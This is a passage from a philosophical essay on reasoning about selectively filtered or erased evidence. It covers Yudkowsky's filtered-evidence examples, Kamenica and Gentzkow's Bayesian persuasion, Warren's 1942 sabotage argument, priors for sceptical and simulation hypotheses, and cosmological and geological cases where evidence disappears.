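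A fabricator may filter the evidence instead of erasing it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains how to reason in such cases, using a coin that comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, both equally likely at first. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

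What the listener should conclude depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If he had decided in advance to report these three however they landed, the three heads make the odds 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. The same true sentence supports opposite conclusions under different rules, so the listener has to account for the rule the speaker followed.

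Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens the second door to show an empty room. She would see the same empty room under each of three rules the host might be following, but whether she should switch to the third door depends on the rule. If he always opens an empty door that she did not pick, she should switch, because the third door now has a two in three chance of hiding the prize. If he always opens the second door regardless of what is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when her first choice was right, she should stay with the first door.

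A listener who is wrong about how a reporter chooses what to report can end up believing almost anything. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a coin that comes up heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about a hundred tails, and a dishonest reporter can announce only those. If the listener thinks the reported flips were chosen at random, and the alternative is a coin that comes up tails 99% of the time, each reported tail multiplies the odds of that wrong hypothesis by 99. Three tails are enough to take it from even odds to almost a million to one.

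The inquirer's listening station raises the same problem. Suppose it has recorded 10,000 hours, with someone transmitting in 9,000 of them, and the fabricator forwards only the 1,000 silent hours. If she believes the station picks recordings at random, each silent one multiplies the odds of EMPTY over POPULATED by ten. If she knew that it forwards only silence, she could learn nothing from the static on the recordings. She could still learn from their number, because in an empty world the station would have sent all 10,000. The missing recordings would reveal the transmissions, just as the seven unmentioned flips reveal the tails. The fabricator could prevent this by setting the station to send exactly 1,000 silent recordings regardless of what it picks up.

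Weighing evidence by the rule that selected it is therefore good advice, but the inquirer may be unable to follow it. She would have to list the rules that might be operating, give each a credence, and work out how probable her recordings are under each one. Some of the rules may depend on her own reasoning. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post considered a salesman who knows that his listeners discount one-sided arguments, and who could therefore argue badly for one box to make them choose the other. A responsive fabricator can mislead the inquirer in the same way if he can predict her corrections.

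The inquirer's problem is also circular. A listener who hears about the coin knows that there is a speaker and only has to work out the speaker's rule. The inquirer doesn't know whether anyone is selecting her evidence, and this is a large part of her original question, because someone is selecting it if ERASED is true and nobody is if EMPTY is true. She cannot use the selection rule to decide between the hypotheses, because finding out which rule applies would already decide between them.

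Courts reduce the problem by hearing from both the prosecution and the defence. Yudkowsky notes that each has a motive to present what the other would leave out. The inquirer hears from only one side, since the fabricator has blocked everyone who might want her to know that they exist. Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because a biased person selected it. If diamonds are more common in boxes with a blue stamp, the stamp is still evidence when a salesman points it out. Similarly, the possibility of a fabricator does not entitle the inquirer to ignore her surveys, which count heavily against POPULATED.

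### Deceiving someone who knows the rule

An inquirer who did know the fabricator's rule would have some protection. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains a law that limits how far anyone can expect evidence to move her. Either E will occur or it won't, so the probability of H is the sum of the probabilities of two cases:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

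P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of her two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is. Her expected posterior therefore equals her prior. If she thinks a result would strengthen her belief, she must also think its absence would weaken it.

Before her surveys, the inquirer gave a blank result a probability of 0.1009 and finding a trace a probability of 0.8991. A blank result would raise her credence in ERASED to 9.9%, while a trace would lower it to zero, because ERASED in its total form leaves no traces. The weighted average is 0.1009 × 0.099 + 0.8991 × 0, which is 0.01, her prior. So ERASED was open to refutation when she started, and she thought it about 90% likely that she would refute it. But she could never refute ERASED without also refuting EMPTY, since any trace of other agents would refute both.

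The law applies to the average across inquirers, so an individual inquirer can still be predictably misled. Across the 10,000 worlds, average credence in EMPTY is 9% both before and after the surveys, because the inquirers who find traces drop to zero, which offsets the rise among those who find none. But in each of the 100 erased worlds, the fabricator can be certain that he will raise his inquirer's credence from 9% to 89%.

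Someone who controls the evidence can also gain while leaving average credence unchanged. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

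If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge calculates that a defendant in this group is as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough to convict, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor designed it that way.

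The judge has the probabilities right. Her average credence in guilt is still 30%, since it is one half for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40. The prosecutor gains because she convicts once her credence reaches a threshold. Making her more certain about the guilty would bring him no more convictions, so he accepts less certainty about them in order to raise doubt about some of the innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a persuader can gain in this way whenever the other person would not already do what he wants and a slight change in her beliefs would not change her decision.

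If inquirers know how often fabricators erase traces, erasure works only while it is fairly rare. Suppose that each inquirer stops searching once her credence in EMPTY reaches one half. If fabricators erase the traces in about 890 of the 9,100 worlds that contain other agents, roughly 1,800 inquirers will find nothing, including the 900 who are alone and the few who are unlucky. Their credence in EMPTY will be just above one half, so they will all stop. If fabricators erase the traces in many more worlds, that credence will fall below one half and the inquirers will keep looking. If they erase the traces in every populated world, all inquirers will find nothing whether or not they are alone, so their credence in EMPTY will stay at 9%.

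The fabricators would struggle to keep to such a limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it. No law binds a fabricator in this way, and each one would prefer to erase the traces in his own world whatever the others do. If the inquirers foresee this, they will stop treating blank surveys as a sign that they are alone. The fabricator in the original story doesn't face this problem, because his inquirer has never considered that a fabricator might exist.

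### Finding a plot in the silence

An inquirer who has learned about fabricators might make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of traces as a sign of their work. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, reasoned this way in February 1942. After just over two months of war with Japan, there had been no sabotage in California, and many people inferred that nobody had planned any. Warren told a congressional committee that the quiet was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" (Warren 1942, *National Defense Migration*). He said it convinced him, perhaps more than any other factor, that enemy supporters in the state were waiting for an appointed date, as the attackers of Pearl Harbor had done.

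The committee's chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves early, and Warren agreed, saying that scattered attacks would have put the authorities on their guard. He drew a similar inference from the lack of informants. He had asked roughly forty district attorneys and forty sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them about disloyal activity, and all of them said no. Warren found this almost unbelievable, because German and Italian residents often volunteered information. He did not mention that Japanese residents might have had nothing to report.

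*Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses the argument from missing sabotage as an example of breaking the law about averages. If a lack of sabotage were evidence for a network of saboteurs, then actual sabotage would have to be evidence against one. The essay compares this argument to the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life too, because they said witches try to look virtuous. They also treated both fear in prison and a lack of fear as signs of guilt.

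This criticism is right if the only question is whether there were any saboteurs. But Warren's remarks about timing allow a more charitable reading with three hypotheses: a disciplined network is waiting, scattered saboteurs act when they can, or there are no saboteurs. Two quiet months would be certain under the first and third hypotheses, but would have a probability of, say, only 0.1 under the second. If each hypothesis has a prior of one third, two quiet months raise the probability of a waiting network from 33% to about 48%. The laws of probability allow this because scattered attacks would have lowered the probability of a waiting network.

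The probability that there are no saboteurs also rises to about 48%, and the probability that there are saboteurs of any kind falls from 67% to 52%. The quiet counts against scattered saboteurs, as the inquirer's surveys count against POPULATED, and it supports the two remaining hypotheses equally. Just as the inquirer left ERASED out of her first calculation, Warren left out the counterpart of EMPTY, that there were no saboteurs. He had told the committee that the enemy had "unquestionably" planned such activities for California. Given that assumption, quiet did suggest a disciplined network, but his belief that there was any network had to be based on something other than the quiet.

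Warren did offer other evidence, mainly maps showing Japanese-owned or Japanese-occupied land near airfields, factories and power lines. When a congressman suggested that the owners might just have been shrewd investors, Warren conceded this was possible but doubted it. He welcomed the president's new order allowing the army to remove people from the coast. The wave of sabotage he predicted never came. By his count, almost 100,000 Japanese people lived in California, two thirds of them born in America. When the congressman asked if there was any way to know which of them were loyal, Warren said there was none.

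## How probable a fabricated world is before any observation

Under a total fabrication, the inquirer's blank surveys leave the odds of EMPTY to ERASED at their starting value, which was nine to one in the worked example. If she had kept the prior of 0.09 for EMPTY but given ERASED a prior of one in a million, she would end up almost certain that she is alone. With equal priors, forty years of work would leave her undecided between the two. Her conclusion therefore depends on whether she had good reason to think ERASED improbable before she looked.

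ERASED makes two claims, that there are other agents and that someone has removed all their traces, so its prior is a product:

P(ERASED) = P(others exist) × P(all traces removed | others exist)

In the example, the first factor is 0.91, the sum of the priors of POPULATED and ERASED, and the second is about 0.011. Because she began by expecting others to exist, only the second factor can make ERASED improbable. A stronger expectation would make EMPTY less probable relative to ERASED. If she had been 99.9% sure that others exist and the second factor had stayed at 0.011, ERASED would be about eleven times as probable as EMPTY after her blank surveys.

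### Worlds in which observation fails

Schwarz gives the most direct argument for a low prior. He imagines worlds that match ours in everything observed so far and turn into plum jam tomorrow. There are at least as many of these as worlds that carry on as usual, and past observations fit both kinds equally well. Anyone who expects an ordinary tomorrow must therefore have given the plum jam worlds a much lower prior. He says the same about the possibility that he is standing on a battlefield, living the outward life of Napoleon, while hallucinating that he is typing in a café.

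Schwarz thinks simulations are no better. Even if Chalmers is right that simulated trees are real trees, a simulation has an outer layer that its inhabitants never observe. Schwarz compares this layer to angels made of ectoplasm who crowd the café without touching anything. He holds that all these scenarios, in which empirical methods fail, deserve negligible credence from the start. He admits that this begs the question against someone who believes we live in a simulation, and thinks nobody should argue with a sceptic on the sceptic's own terms.

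His position is stronger than this admission suggests. A person who refused to discount the plum jam worlds could never expect anything on the basis of experience, so learning requires some discount of this kind. But this defence hardly applies to ERASED. An inquirer who gave ERASED a prior of 10%, or even 50%, could go on learning about tides, sediments and radio, because her fabricator leaves those alone. She would lose only the ability to infer from silence that nobody is there.

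The rule also cannot apply to every case in which someone arranges evidence to mislead. People often hide things from each other, and detectives discover this by empirical methods. A rule that gave every concealment negligible credence would conflict with their findings. So Schwarz's argument works well against plum jam, but the inquirer needs a further reason to give ERASED negligible credence too.

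### The length of a description

Simplicity might be one reason to think a fabricated world improbable before any observation. A description of a fabricated world seems to need everything that goes into describing the apparent world, plus a fabricator. Gabriel Wu's *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios* makes this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A row of 29 a's followed by a b has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length has higher complexity, since a program can do little better than spell it out.

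Wu assigns a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ to the universe having a complexity of n bits, and divides this equally among the universes of that complexity. There are at most 2ⁿ of them, so each gets about 2⁻²ⁿ. Ten extra bits therefore make a universe about a million times less probable. The choice of 2⁻ⁿ is arbitrary, as Wu says, but most reasonable alternatives lead to similar conclusions.

There is a limit to how improbable a scenario can be if a person can think of it, however absurd it is. Wu's example is a universe created by Beatriz, a green goddess with 17 horns who rewards the dead with dandelions according to how many Cheetos they ate. A fairly short addition to the program for the ordinary universe would produce her. The longer program runs the ordinary universe, stops at the second when somebody thinks of Beatriz, finds that person and outputs the content of that person's thought. Picking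 out the second takes about 60 bits, the right star 80, and one human being 35. Wu rounds the total of 175 up to 200 to be safe. Any scenario that a person can think of is therefore at least 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ times as probable as the ordinary view of the universe.

That number is about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, and Wu doubts that it should affect what anyone does. A nonzero prior is still useful, because strong enough evidence can raise any prior except zero. Suppose a voice from the sky correctly announced the results of 400 coin tosses before the inquirer made them. If some scenario predicted this, and it would be luck on the ordinary view, the announcement would raise the scenario's probability from Wu's minimum to even odds.

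The bound is rough, since the program would also need instructions for turning a sketchy thought into a whole world. It is also only a minimum, and the probability of ERASED is likely far higher. Complexity in this sense depends on a universe's laws and starting conditions, and very little on how many things it contains. The laws of the inquirer's world have already produced one agent, so a second needs no new laws, and a universe in which agents arise exactly once might even take longer to specify. Simplicity is therefore a good argument against Beatriz but not against neighbours, even secretive ones.

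### Whether a fabricator explains anything

David Deutsch (1997) makes a different objection in *The Fabric of Reality*, that such hypotheses depend on the explanation they contradict. His main example is what he calls the Inquisition's theory, after the view the Inquisition forced Galileo to endorse. On this theory, the Earth stands still, and the planets travel through space in complicated loops that look from the Earth exactly as they would if the Earth and planets orbited the Sun. No observation from the Earth can refute this. But if someone asks why Mars went backwards across the sky last month, the only answer is that this is how it would look if the heliocentric theory were true. Nobody can use the Inquisition's theory without first understanding the heliocentric theory, so Deutsch regards it as the heliocentric theory with a needless complication.

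Deutsch treats the planetarium hypothesis the same way. To fit modern observations, the planetarium would have to redirect radar pulses, capture space probes and astronauts, and send the astronauts home with suitable moon rocks and altered memories. Deutsch agrees that no experiment can exclude this, but he thinks we can reject it because it is a worse explanation than its rival, even by its own standards.

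Part of this applies to ERASED. Suppose the inquirer asks why there is no smoke on the horizon. Under EMPTY, nobody has lit a fire. Under ERASED, somebody put the fires out because smoke would have given them away. To predict what he will put out next, she has to work out what an empty world would look like. The explanations for everything else, such as the tides and the shapes of the valleys, are the same under both hypotheses.

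It is less clear that borrowing makes a hypothesis improbable. Nobody can explain a forged Vermeer without mentioning Vermeer, but forged Vermeers exist. Deutsch leaves room for this. He prefers invisible photons to invisible angels who behave just like photons because nobody has an independent explanation of why angels would pretend to be photons. A forger does have a reason to pretend, which is money. Deutsch's objection to ERASED is therefore only as strong as the inquirer's grounds for thinking that nobody would have a reason to hide from her.

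### What a deceiver might want

In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer (2016) tries to show that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is improbable, not just unsatisfying. He had not read Deutsch's book, but when a reader summarized its argument for him, he objected that it did not show that the hypothesis was improbable. If scientists really were stimulating a brain, he argued, that would trivially be the explanation of its experiences, however bad it seemed to the brain.

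Huemer's own argument begins with the "broad hypothesis" that I am a brain in a vat and scientists are giving me some experiences or other. This fits almost any experiences I could have, so it gives very little probability to the ones I do have. Huemer had a computer fill a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours 200 times, and every image looked like static. Almost all possible sequences of experience would be just as incoherent, so if each were equally likely, a brain in a vat would have almost no chance of a coherent life.

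A sceptic can reply that scientists would not choose at random. Huemer agrees that it is better to consider what the scientists might want, but thinks the result is much the same. They might want to give the brain pleasure, a sensation of purple, a funny story or a lesson in virtue. A perfect imitation of a dull life in the early twenty-first century is a rather odd thing to want. It would also require equipment that never lags and a vast program in which nobody ever notices a bug. Huemer does not estimate these probabilities numerically.

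The sceptic can simply add the right aims and skills to the hypothesis. Call the vat V and these further assumptions A. Then

P(V and A) = P(V) × P(A | V)

If only one vat project in a thousand would produce an ordinary life, the broad hypothesis predicts ordinary life with a probability of 0.001. The narrow hypothesis predicts it with certainty, but its prior is a thousand times smaller. The product of prior and likelihood is the same for both, so the sceptic gains nothing by choosing the narrow hypothesis.

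ERASED is a narrow hypothesis of this sort because it defines the fabricator by what he wants the inquirer to see. A broad version would be only that she has a neighbour who can alter what she observes. Such a neighbour might trade with her, teach her, frighten her, steal her firewood or take no interest in her. The second factor in ERASED's prior is the probability that he instead hides from her, and does it perfectly.

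ERASED is much less improbable than Huemer takes the brain in a vat to be. The largest improbabilities in his argument come from the need to produce a coherent world, but in ERASED real mountains and real weather provide that coherence. Hiding is also a less peculiar aim than simulating someone's dull life, since hunters, thieves and birdwatchers all have reasons to hide. The demand for skill is harder to meet, because the fabricator must go forty years without a slip and must clear up after any other agents. Suppose that one neighbour in five would want to hide from her and that one in twenty of those could manage it. The second factor is then 0.01, close to the figure in the worked example. These numbers are guesses, but only a much lower guess about motive or skill would bring the probability of ERASED down to one in a million.

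Huemer would take an unusual hypothesis seriously, as an ordinary new theory about the world, if it could explain only experiences roughly like ours. Copernicus's theory contradicted what everyone could see, but it would have been hard to defend if the planets had never appeared to move backwards. ERASED meets this condition better than the vat does, since a single ruin would refute its total form. But its precision comes from the aim built into it, and that aim lowers its prior probability.

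Huemer's method also depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a traveller covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is one half. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally likely, the chance is two thirds. Huemer prefers the second answer because the speed explains the duration, but he admits that he has no complete rule for such choices. An inquirer who has never met another agent has even less basis for listing the aims such an agent might have.

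### The simulation argument

Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument supports the opposite conclusion. He claims that what scientists already believe about computers should make us take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation. A simulation counts as a fabricated world only if its makers mean to mislead the people in it, but those people could be wrong about who else exists whatever the makers intend.

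Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, sets out the reasoning formally. Estimates of the physical limits of computing suggest that a very advanced civilization could run enormous numbers of simulations of its own ancestors, with conscious people inside. If so, at least one of these claims is true:

- Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become that advanced.
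- Almost no civilizations that do become that advanced are interested in simulating their ancestors.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom then applies a restricted principle of indifference. If 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects, and I know nothing else relevant, my credence that I carry it should be 0.6. Similarly, if almost everyone with experiences like mine is simulated, I should be almost certain that I am simulated. Someone who has a credence of 0.7 that one of the first two claims is true should have a credence of at least 0.3 in the third, so her credence that she is simulated should be about 0.3 or more.

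*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2021) argues for the stronger conclusion that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. Thomas asks what ratio of simulated to unsimulated people I should expect if I assume I am not simulated, counting only people to whom the world looks broadly as it does to me. He proves that, under certain conditions, the odds that I am simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio. He therefore does not need to show that simulated people actually outnumber the rest.

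Suppose that, if I am not simulated, there is a one in a thousand chance that my descendants will create a million simulated people like me for every unsimulated one, and otherwise they will create none. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 1,000. If I assign one unit of probability to being unsimulated and having descendants who create these simulations, I must assign 999 units to being unsimulated and having descendants who create none. That makes 1,000 units for being unsimulated. By indifference, being one of the simulated people gets a million units, because there are a million of them for each unsimulated person in a world with simulations. The odds that I am simulated are therefore 1,000 to 1, even though I think such simulations are very unlikely if I am not in one.

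The result links the probability that a person is simulated to the probability that her descendants create those simulations, but it doesn't settle which one she should revise. She can keep a credence of only 1% that she is simulated if she lowers the chance that her descendants create those simulations from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred million. That requires a lot of confidence about the plans of remote descendants. Thomas accepts that one could resist his argument on empirical grounds, for instance by disputing Bostrom's claims about computing power.

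### Whether the argument undermines itself

Birch objects that Bostrom must be sceptical about some things and not others. To estimate what computers could do, Bostrom must assume that we have good evidence about physics. To apply the principle of indifference, he must assume that we have no evidence of being flesh-and-blood humans with two real hands, because such evidence would count against our being simulated. But our evidence about our hands seems at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computing.

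One reply is that even a simulated person can learn something about real computers, because the machine that runs her world must be at least as powerful as any machine inside it. Birch answers that the simulators could make one observer believe that she had seen evidence of a powerful machine, which would take much less computing power than creating one inside the simulation. A simulated person can therefore infer only that it is possible to run at least one simulation.

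Schwarz similarly objects that if I conclude that I am probably simulated, and empirical methods are unreliable in a simulation, then I should no longer trust the physics that led me to that conclusion. He blames the principle of indifference. On his view, I should not divide my credence equally among all the people I might be, because scenarios in which empirical methods fail deserve very low credence even when some people in the same world are actually in them.

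To avoid Birch's objection, Thomas estimates the ratio on the assumption that I am not simulated, in which case I can trust my physics. He still needs indifference, so Schwarz's objection remains. He also needs to assume that nothing else I know bears much on whether I am simulated, which he admits is debatable. If I really know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, that counts against a simulation, because its makers would hardly bother to build all that empty space. Even finding a laboratory full of simulations would not clearly help his case. If people at the bottom level made 100 simulated worlds and each of those contained 100 more, about 99% of all worlds would contain no simulations, so a world with such a laboratory would be atypical.

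Schwarz's distinction between positive and negative conclusions leads him to concede that, if Chalmers is right about truth in simulations, an argument whose empirical premises are all positive does not undermine itself. Schwarz would still reject the argument's use of indifference, but he accepts that believing in a simulation on empirical grounds may not be incoherent. Bostrom's premises may not all be positive, however. The claim that computers can perform a given number of operations is positive, but the claim that a conscious brain needs nothing beyond such operations looks at least partly negative.

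The concession matters more for ERASED, and it does not depend on Chalmers. Suppose the inquirer's own experiments show that a filled quarry turns into a natural-looking hollow within ten years, and that a small transmitter can drown out a distant one. These positive conclusions make ERASED somewhat more probable, because they show that a fabricator's job is easier than she had thought. They would still be true if ERASED were true, because her fabricator does not change the physics. She therefore cannot dismiss the case for ERASED as self-undermining, although she could dismiss a case for being a brain in a vat on that ground.

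### Ordinary deceptions

Small fabrications are common, and some are on record. People forge paintings, stage photographs and invent data, and investigators sometimes catch them. A museum can therefore estimate how probable it is that a new acquisition is a fake by looking up how often dealers have sold fakes before, without having to settle how simple the universe is.

Philosophers have mostly concentrated on the large cases. Smith, in *Scepticism by a Thousand Cuts*, argues that this was a mistake, because their answers do not carry over to the small ones. His example is a visitor to a zoo who sees striped animals in an enclosure marked "Zebras". They might be mules the zoo has painted. Putnam's argument about what a brain in a vat can think does not help here, since the visitor can think about mules. Wittgenstein's idea that some assumptions, such as the existence of external objects,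 are so basic to inquiry that they need no evidence does not help either, because whether these animals are mules is an ordinary question that a DNA test or some paint stripper would answer.

Duncan Pritchard answers that the visitor knows zoos are generally honest and have little to gain from fooling the public, which is evidence against painted mules. Smith replies with a new hypothesis, that zoos are generally honest but this one has painted its mules. The general honesty of zoos cannot count against this hypothesis, because the hypothesis entails it. The sceptic can build any other background evidence into the hypothesis in the same way. If E is all my evidence and P is something I believe, then "E, but not P" fits my evidence perfectly, unless E makes P certain.

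Smith combines this with two principles that many philosophers find attractive. One is the principle about entailment that the sceptic used in the argument about having hands. The other is that nobody can know a possible hypothesis to be false without evidence against it. Together they imply that the visitor does not know that the animals are zebras. The same argument applies to almost any belief that rests on less than conclusive evidence, so a sceptic could challenge our knowledge one belief at a time without mentioning demons or vats. Smith does not offer a solution here, but he thinks it must come from re-examining these principles.

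Smith's argument threatens the visitor's knowledge more than her confidence. Suppose inspectors test the zebras at 1,000 zoos and find painted mules at two of them. Before she looks, she can give painted mules a probability of about 0.002 at a zoo she knows nothing else about. Adding the claim that most zoos are honest does not make the hypothesis more probable. Smith is sympathetic to the idea that his embellished hypotheses are improbable from the start, but he argues that, on the principle about evidence, improbability alone does not let anyone know that they are false.

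Track records include only the deceptions that someone detected. If a third zoo had mules that fooled the inspectors, the true rate would be 0.003, but the recorded rate would be lower. The better the deceivers are, the more the recorded rate understates the true one.

The inquirer doesn't have even an incomplete record, because she has never met another agent and can study only her own habits. If she has ever covered her tracks while hunting, she knows that agents sometimes do this, but she can learn little from one case about how often or how well others would do it.

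To judge how probable ERASED is, she needs to estimate how likely it is that there is one agent with the motive and the stamina to keep up the deception. A single fabricator who has decided to hide will clean up every valley he can reach, so the chance that all of a hundred valleys have been cleaned up could be nearly as high as the chance for one. Treating ERASED as a long series of small deceptions would make it look far less probable. If the chance for each valley is one in ten, multiplying gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for all hundred, which would be right if a different person decided about each valley independently.

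## Evidence that disappears without a deceiver

A physical process that acts everywhere can remove the traces from a hundred valleys as thoroughly as a single fabricator could. If such processes can lead competent inquirers into lasting error, the argument against empirical method does not need a fabricator, and deception matters less to it than the story suggests.

### Astronomers in the far future

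The expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which makes up about 70% of the universe and seems to keep the same density as space grows. In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, Krauss and Scherrer (2007) argue that if the acceleration continues, astronomers will lose the three observations that are today's main evidence for the Big Bang. These are that distant galaxies are moving away from us, that a faint microwave glow from the hot early universe fills the sky, and that light elements exist in the proportions a hot beginning would have produced.

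Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours together, and they should eventually merge into one galaxy. The expansion of the universe carries everything else away. In about 100 billion years, roughly seven times the universe's present age, all other galaxies will have passed the event horizon, the distance beyond which light sent towards us never arrives. Nobody will see them cross it, because light they sent earlier will keep arriving. That light will stretch to longer and longer wavelengths, and will be undetectable by the time the longest-lived stars are dying. The stars that remain visible will show no sign of the expansion, because the galaxy's gravity holds them together.

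The microwave glow will stretch too. After 100 billion years its typical wavelength will be about a metre, and the glow will be around a trillion times weaker than now. Before the universe reaches 50 times its present age, the wavelength will be about 300 kilometres. The thin gas between the stars blocks waves that long, so no one inside the galaxy could receive them.

The early universe turned about a quarter of its ordinary matter into helium and left a little deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Stars make more helium and destroy deuterium. After many generations of stars, helium may make up 60% of the galaxy's ordinary matter, and hardly any of the original deuterium will be left. Astronomers now measure deuterium in distant gas clouds with bright quasars behind them, but by then both the clouds and the quasars will be beyond the horizon.

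Future astronomers will not be able to infer the expansion from theory either. Georges Lemaître inferred it from general relativity, but his inference assumes that matter is spread evenly through space. Future astronomers will see one galaxy surrounded by emptiness, which general relativity allows without any expansion. Krauss and Scherrer expect them to conclude that they live in a static "island universe", as most astronomers believed around 1900.

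These astronomers will still get a lot right. The oldest stars will give them a minimum age for their galaxy, and the amount of helium will give them a maximum, so they will know that it had a beginning. They will go wrong mainly in what they rule out, concluding that nothing lies outside the galaxy and that space is not expanding. The inquirer likewise has an accurate map but a false belief about what else exists.

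The first premise of the five-premise argument can therefore be that the expansion of the universe, rather than a fabricator, can give astronomers the observations they would have in a static universe. This version has an advantage on the strong reading of "can" because it relies on known physical processes and does not need an agent with unusual skill. Krauss and Scherrer note that astronomers living when the universe was a tenth of its current age could not have detected dark energy. Today's astronomers may likewise be living too late, or too early, to observe something important.

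### Stars that escape the galaxy

Loeb (2011), in *Cosmology with Hypervelocity Stars*, replies that some evidence of the expansion will survive. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way occasionally flings a star out of the galaxy at about 1,000 kilometres per second. This happens once every 10,000 to 1,000,000 years, and the supply of stars should last into the distant future. Each escaping star has an acceleration of

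−GM/r² + H²r

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the galaxy, r the star's distance from its centre and H the rate of expansion that dark energy produces. The first term is the galaxy's pull, which weakens with distance, and the second is the effect of dark energy, which grows with distance. For a galaxy ten trillion times as massive as the Sun, the two balance at about 7.5 million light-years. A typical escaping star takes about two billion years to get there, and most such stars live much longer.

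In a static universe without dark energy, the star would keep slowing down. In ours, it speeds up once it passes the balance point, and very far out its speed is almost proportional to its distance. Edwin Hubble found the same pattern among galaxies. So the two hypotheses are not empirically equivalent, and the future astronomers are like the inquirer who never dives to the wrecks on the seabed.

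Loeb also points to the density of the merged galaxy, which would indicate how dense the universe was when the galaxy formed, and to the ages of its stars, which would help to date the Big Bang. Krauss and Scherrer expect newer helium to swamp the original helium, but Loeb suggests looking at stars with few heavy elements, because earlier stars had hardly altered their material. From these stars, astronomers could infer that the universe was once hot.

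Loeb estimated that even in the most favourable case, the best instruments then in prospect would be about thirty times too insensitive to detect the acceleration of an escaping star today, but he points out that astronomers have about a trillion years to improve them. It is less certain that anyone would think to look. A single star that sped up as it left the galaxy would give astronomers a reason to suspect something like dark energy. But Loeb infers the early universe's density from the galaxy's density, using a theory of how galaxies form in an expanding universe. That inference would help astronomers test the Big Bang if they had already thought of it, but would probably not suggest the idea. Loeb also mentions that they may have inherited cosmology textbooks, from which they could learn it.

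Both calculations assume that the density of dark energy stays constant. If it fell far enough, the distant galaxies might never disappear.

### An industrial civilization in the rocks

Evidence on Earth disappears much faster. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) ask whether geologists could detect an industrial civilization that existed many millions of years ago. They define such a civilization as one that harnesses external energy on a global scale, as humans have done for about 300 years. The inquirer faces a similar question about whether she has always been alone, which is separate from whether she is alone now.

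A civilization's ruins would not last. The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev desert, is about 1.8 million years old. The ocean floor sinks back into the Earth's interior, so it holds no sediment older than about 170 million years. Fossils are also rare. Palaeontologists have only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaurs, and a species that existed for as short a time as ours has so far might have left none. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and geologists can examine only a tiny fraction of land surfaces that old. Schmidt and Frank conclude that there is little chance of finding objects or bones from a civilization older than about four million years.

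Chemical traces are more durable, but many of them have natural causes too.

| Trace | Does it last for millions of years? | Can nature produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Less carbon-13, from burning fossil fuels | Yes | Yes, when volcanic activity heats carbon-rich rock |
| Oxygen isotopes that record warming | Yes, in the shells of sea creatures | Yes, in any warm period |
| Extra metals in sediment | Yes | Yes, several ancient events left them |
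| Plastics | Probably | No |
| Other synthetic chemicals | Unknown | Not in some cases |
| Plutonium-244, from a large nuclear war | Yes, with a half-life of 81 million years | Only in supernovae |

Schmidt and Frank compare the geological record humans are leaving with that of the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a sudden warming 56 million years ago. A large amount of carbon entered the air and oceans, perhaps in less than 5,000 years, and temperatures rose by 5 to 7 °C. The usual explanation is that magma pushed into carbon-rich sediments. Between 30% and 50% of one group of tiny seabed organisms died out, and several metals became more common in the sediment. Almost all the changes geologists have found are similar in direction and size to those humans are causing. Human changes seem to be happening faster, but sediment from that time is too blurred to distinguish a few centuries from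 a few thousand years.

Plastic in the rocks would be conclusive evidence of a past civilization, but another civilization might never have made any. A long-lived civilization might also leave less evidence than a short-lived one, because it would have to use resources sustainably to survive, and the more sustainable it became, the less it would change the rocks. The best remaining evidence would be many unrelated changes at the same moment, all within a layer a few centimetres thick, with no single natural cause to explain them.

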